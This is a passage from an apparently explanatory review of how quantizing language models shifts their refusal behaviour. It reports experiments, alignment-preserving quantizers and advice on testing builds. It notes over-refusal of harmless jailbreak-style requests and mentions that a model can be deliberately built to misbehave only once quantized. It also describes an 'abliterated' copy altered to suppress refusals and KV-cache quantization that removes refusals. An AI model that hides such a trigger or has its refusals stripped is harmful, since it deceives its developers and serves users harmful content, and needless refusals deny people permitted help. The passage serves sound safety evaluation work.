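The original Llama complied on 54 prompts where the 4-bit version did not, and the reverse happened on 13, which produced that 10.3-point drop. The difference of 41 prompts is well above the 8 or so that chance alone would typically produce. The 8-bit version complied 1.3 points less often than the original, which could easily be chance.

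The 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5% for the original. Its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed, so it seems to have become more sensitive to the style of a request rather than better at recognising harm. The evidence for this is weaker, because it rests on 22 changed answers out of 210 and Kaya had not registered that comparison in advance.

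### Matched perturbations

To separate the size of the rounding error from its pattern, Kaya built 16-bit versions of Llama-3.2-3B with the weights

W + aE

where W is the original weights, E is the 4-bit rounding error and a is a number. With a = 1, the weights have the same values as in the 4-bit build. With a = −1, a weight that rounding had raised by 0.02 goes down by 0.02 instead. Values of ½ and 2 halve and double the error.

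Six more versions kept the size of the error but changed its pattern. Three shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, and three replaced them with random numbers from a normal distribution. The table gives the results on the same 400 jailbreak prompts and the loss on harmless text written by the original model.

| Error added to the weights | Change in compliance, in points | Increase in loss per token |
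|---|---|---|
| Real error | −10.7 | 0.038 |
| Half the real error | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| Twice the real error | −17.8 | 0.224 |
| Real error, signs reversed | +3.7 | 0.061 |
| Shuffled, three versions | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | 0.066 to 0.069 |
| Random, three versions | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | 0.061 to 0.067 |

The shuffled and random versions average −1.1 points, which is not significantly different from zero. So disturbing Llama's weights by this much doesn't reliably make it more cautious. The effect of the real error grows almost in proportion to its size, and the estimate changes sign when the error does. This is good evidence that the pattern of the errors matters as well as their size.

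The half-size error raises perplexity by only about 0.5%, but it reduces the share of prompts the model complies with by 5.8 percentage points. Anyone who relies on perplexity could miss this change, because a small error can alter refusals, as it can alter answers in general, before it noticeably affects the loss.

Reversing the signs of the errors raised compliance by only 3.7 points. If the effect depended only on the direction of the error, compliance should have risen by about 10 points, as much as it fell in the 4-bit build. The two shifts average −3.3 points, which is the part of the effect that doesn't depend on the sign. Up to a third of the drop could therefore be a general response to disturbing the weights.

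Six random draws are also too few to show how unusual the real error is. Their standard deviation is about 5 points, which puts the 4-bit build less than two standard deviations from their average, and one shuffled version produced more than two thirds of the 4-bit build's shift. Rounding may have no special connection with refusal. Each pattern of errors may change a model's behaviour differently, and this one happened to push Llama strongly towards refusing.

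That would explain why audits get different results even for the same model and method. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama 3.2 3B refused harmful requests 21 to 23 percentage points less often than the original. In Kaya's test, the AWQ build showed no significant change and the GPTQ build complied 5.2 percentage points less often. The prompts and software differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but the quantization method alone doesn't predict how a build will behave.

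Among other builds of Llama-3.2-3B, Q4_K_M made no significant difference to compliance, whereas MXFP4 lowered it by 16 points. MXFP4's errors had almost nothing in common with those of the default 4-bit build, but both builds made the model refuse more. Disturbing Llama's weights may therefore tend to increase refusals more than the six random versions suggest.

Examining a model's activations hasn't been a reliable substitute for testing whether it refuses. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. Kadadekar found that this direction stayed nearly the same in every AWQ and GPTQ build examined, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya measured how far each build's activations had shifted along the direction, and found similar shifts in builds whose behaviour had changed and some whose behaviour hadn't.

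All three of Kaya's models are small, and the matched perturbations cover only two of them. Answers were cut off at 128 tokens, and an automated judge labelled the answers behind the jailbreak result. In the test with human labels, the same judge missed many harmful answers from one model. Llama Guard, a different automated judge, also rated fewer of the 4-bit Llama's answers unsafe, by 7.2 points, so the direction of the main result doesn't depend on one judge.

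These studies concern ordinary rounding, but somebody can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

### Quantizers designed to preserve alignment

Most PTQ methods try to keep a model's outputs close to the original's without giving refusals any special weight. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose a loss that also uses the pretrained model, the version from before the developer's chat and safety training:

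loss = KL(chat ‖ quantized) − α × KL(pretrained ‖ quantized)

Both KL divergences compare next-token probabilities. The first term, computed over the chat model's 500 most likely tokens, pulls the quantized model towards the chat model. The second, computed over the 500 tokens on which the chat and pretrained models differ most, pushes it away from the pretrained model. The method sets α to 0.75 and adjusts only the scaling and rotation applied before rounding.

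This loss can reward a quantized model for overshooting the chat model. Suppose the chat model starts a refusal with probability 90% and a compliant answer with probability 10%, while the pretrained model gives each 50%. An exact copy of the chat model has a loss of −0.38, but a quantized model that starts a refusal with probability 99% has a lower loss of −1.07. Overshooting also lowers the loss at α = 1, where Wee and colleagues state that an exact copy is optimal. A model trained this way could refuse more often than the original, so its developers should also test it on harmless requests.

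Llama 3.1 8B, quantized to 4-bit weights and activations with Wee and colleagues' method, scored 60.1 on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The best rival method scored 57.5 and the unquantized chat model 62.6. The lead over the best rival was only 0.8 points on Llama 2 7B and 0.3 on Qwen2-7B. Wee and colleagues also compared settings of α on SafetyBench itself. Llama 3.1 scored 58.1 at α = 0.5 and 59.0 at α = 1, so part of the method's lead on that model may come from choosing the best setting.

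SafetyBench is a poor test of refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues ran it on an "abliterated" Llama 3.1 8B, a copy altered to suppress its refusals. The copy scored 73.9, the same as the original, although only 63.3% of its answers to open questions were safe, compared with 93.1% for the original. Wee and colleagues provide more direct evidence for Qwen2-7B, which resisted harmful requests better with their method than with rival methods.

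*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, 2026) protects the weights that matter most for fairness and safety while the model is being quantized, without retraining. *Q-resafe* (2025) repairs the model after quantization, which requires additional training data.

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use quantization to restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. They train a simple classifier on the aligned model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then choose quantization settings that keep activations for harmless requests close to their previous values and push those for harmful requests further onto the classifier's harmful side. Across five mixtures of training data, most of which included harmful examples, Llama 2 7B had an average harmful score of 37.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and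 7.6% after Q-realign. Task accuracy fell by less than a point. This result doesn't suggest that ordinary 4-bit rounding makes a model safer, because Q-realign's quantization step is trained to restore refusals and uses 8 bits by default.

### What to test in each build

A developer should run the original and the quantized build with the same program, chat template and prompts. The prompts should include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests written in both styles. Without the harmless requests, a model that refuses too much looks safer. Abbas and colleagues found that NF4 raised refusals of harmless requests by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and lowered them by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

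The results should give the number of changes in each direction as well as the overall rate. With 400 prompts and labels changing on 17% of them, as in the Llama test, a developer can reliably detect a change in that rate only if it is at least about 5.7 points. Detecting a two-point change would take about 3,300 prompts.

An 8-bit copy is a useful baseline and often the safer choice if memory allows, but it needs testing too. The 8-bit software that Abbas and colleagues used can produce different answers when the same prompts are batched differently. With SmolLM2-1.7B, reordering the prompts left only 4% of answers identical and changed 35 of 520 refusal labels. Refusals rose by similar amounts in both orders, 9.2 and 10.0 points, so the overall rate was much more stable than individual answers.

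A refusal test should use the same settings as the deployed model. Some programs quantize the KV cache, the stored attention values that save a model from reprocessing earlier text. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that this removed 15.2% of Mistral-7B's refusals while raising perplexity by only 3%. A Qwen model lost 90.3% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache. Testing the quantized weights with a 16-bit cache would miss these losses.

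A refusal test needs several answers per prompt if the model will be used with random sampling. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B switched between refusing and complying rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at a temperature of 1. With only one answer per prompt, a model whose refusal behaviour hasn't changed could easily appear to have changed.

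People should read a sample of the full answers, especially pairs in which only one model refused. The sample should also include some pairs with matching labels, because an automated judge can make the same mistake on both models. To test truthfulness, a developer can use true and false statements, including ones with "not" and "and", and put multiple-choice options in more than one order. The results apply only to the build that the developer tested, so a new conversion of the same model needs its own tests.
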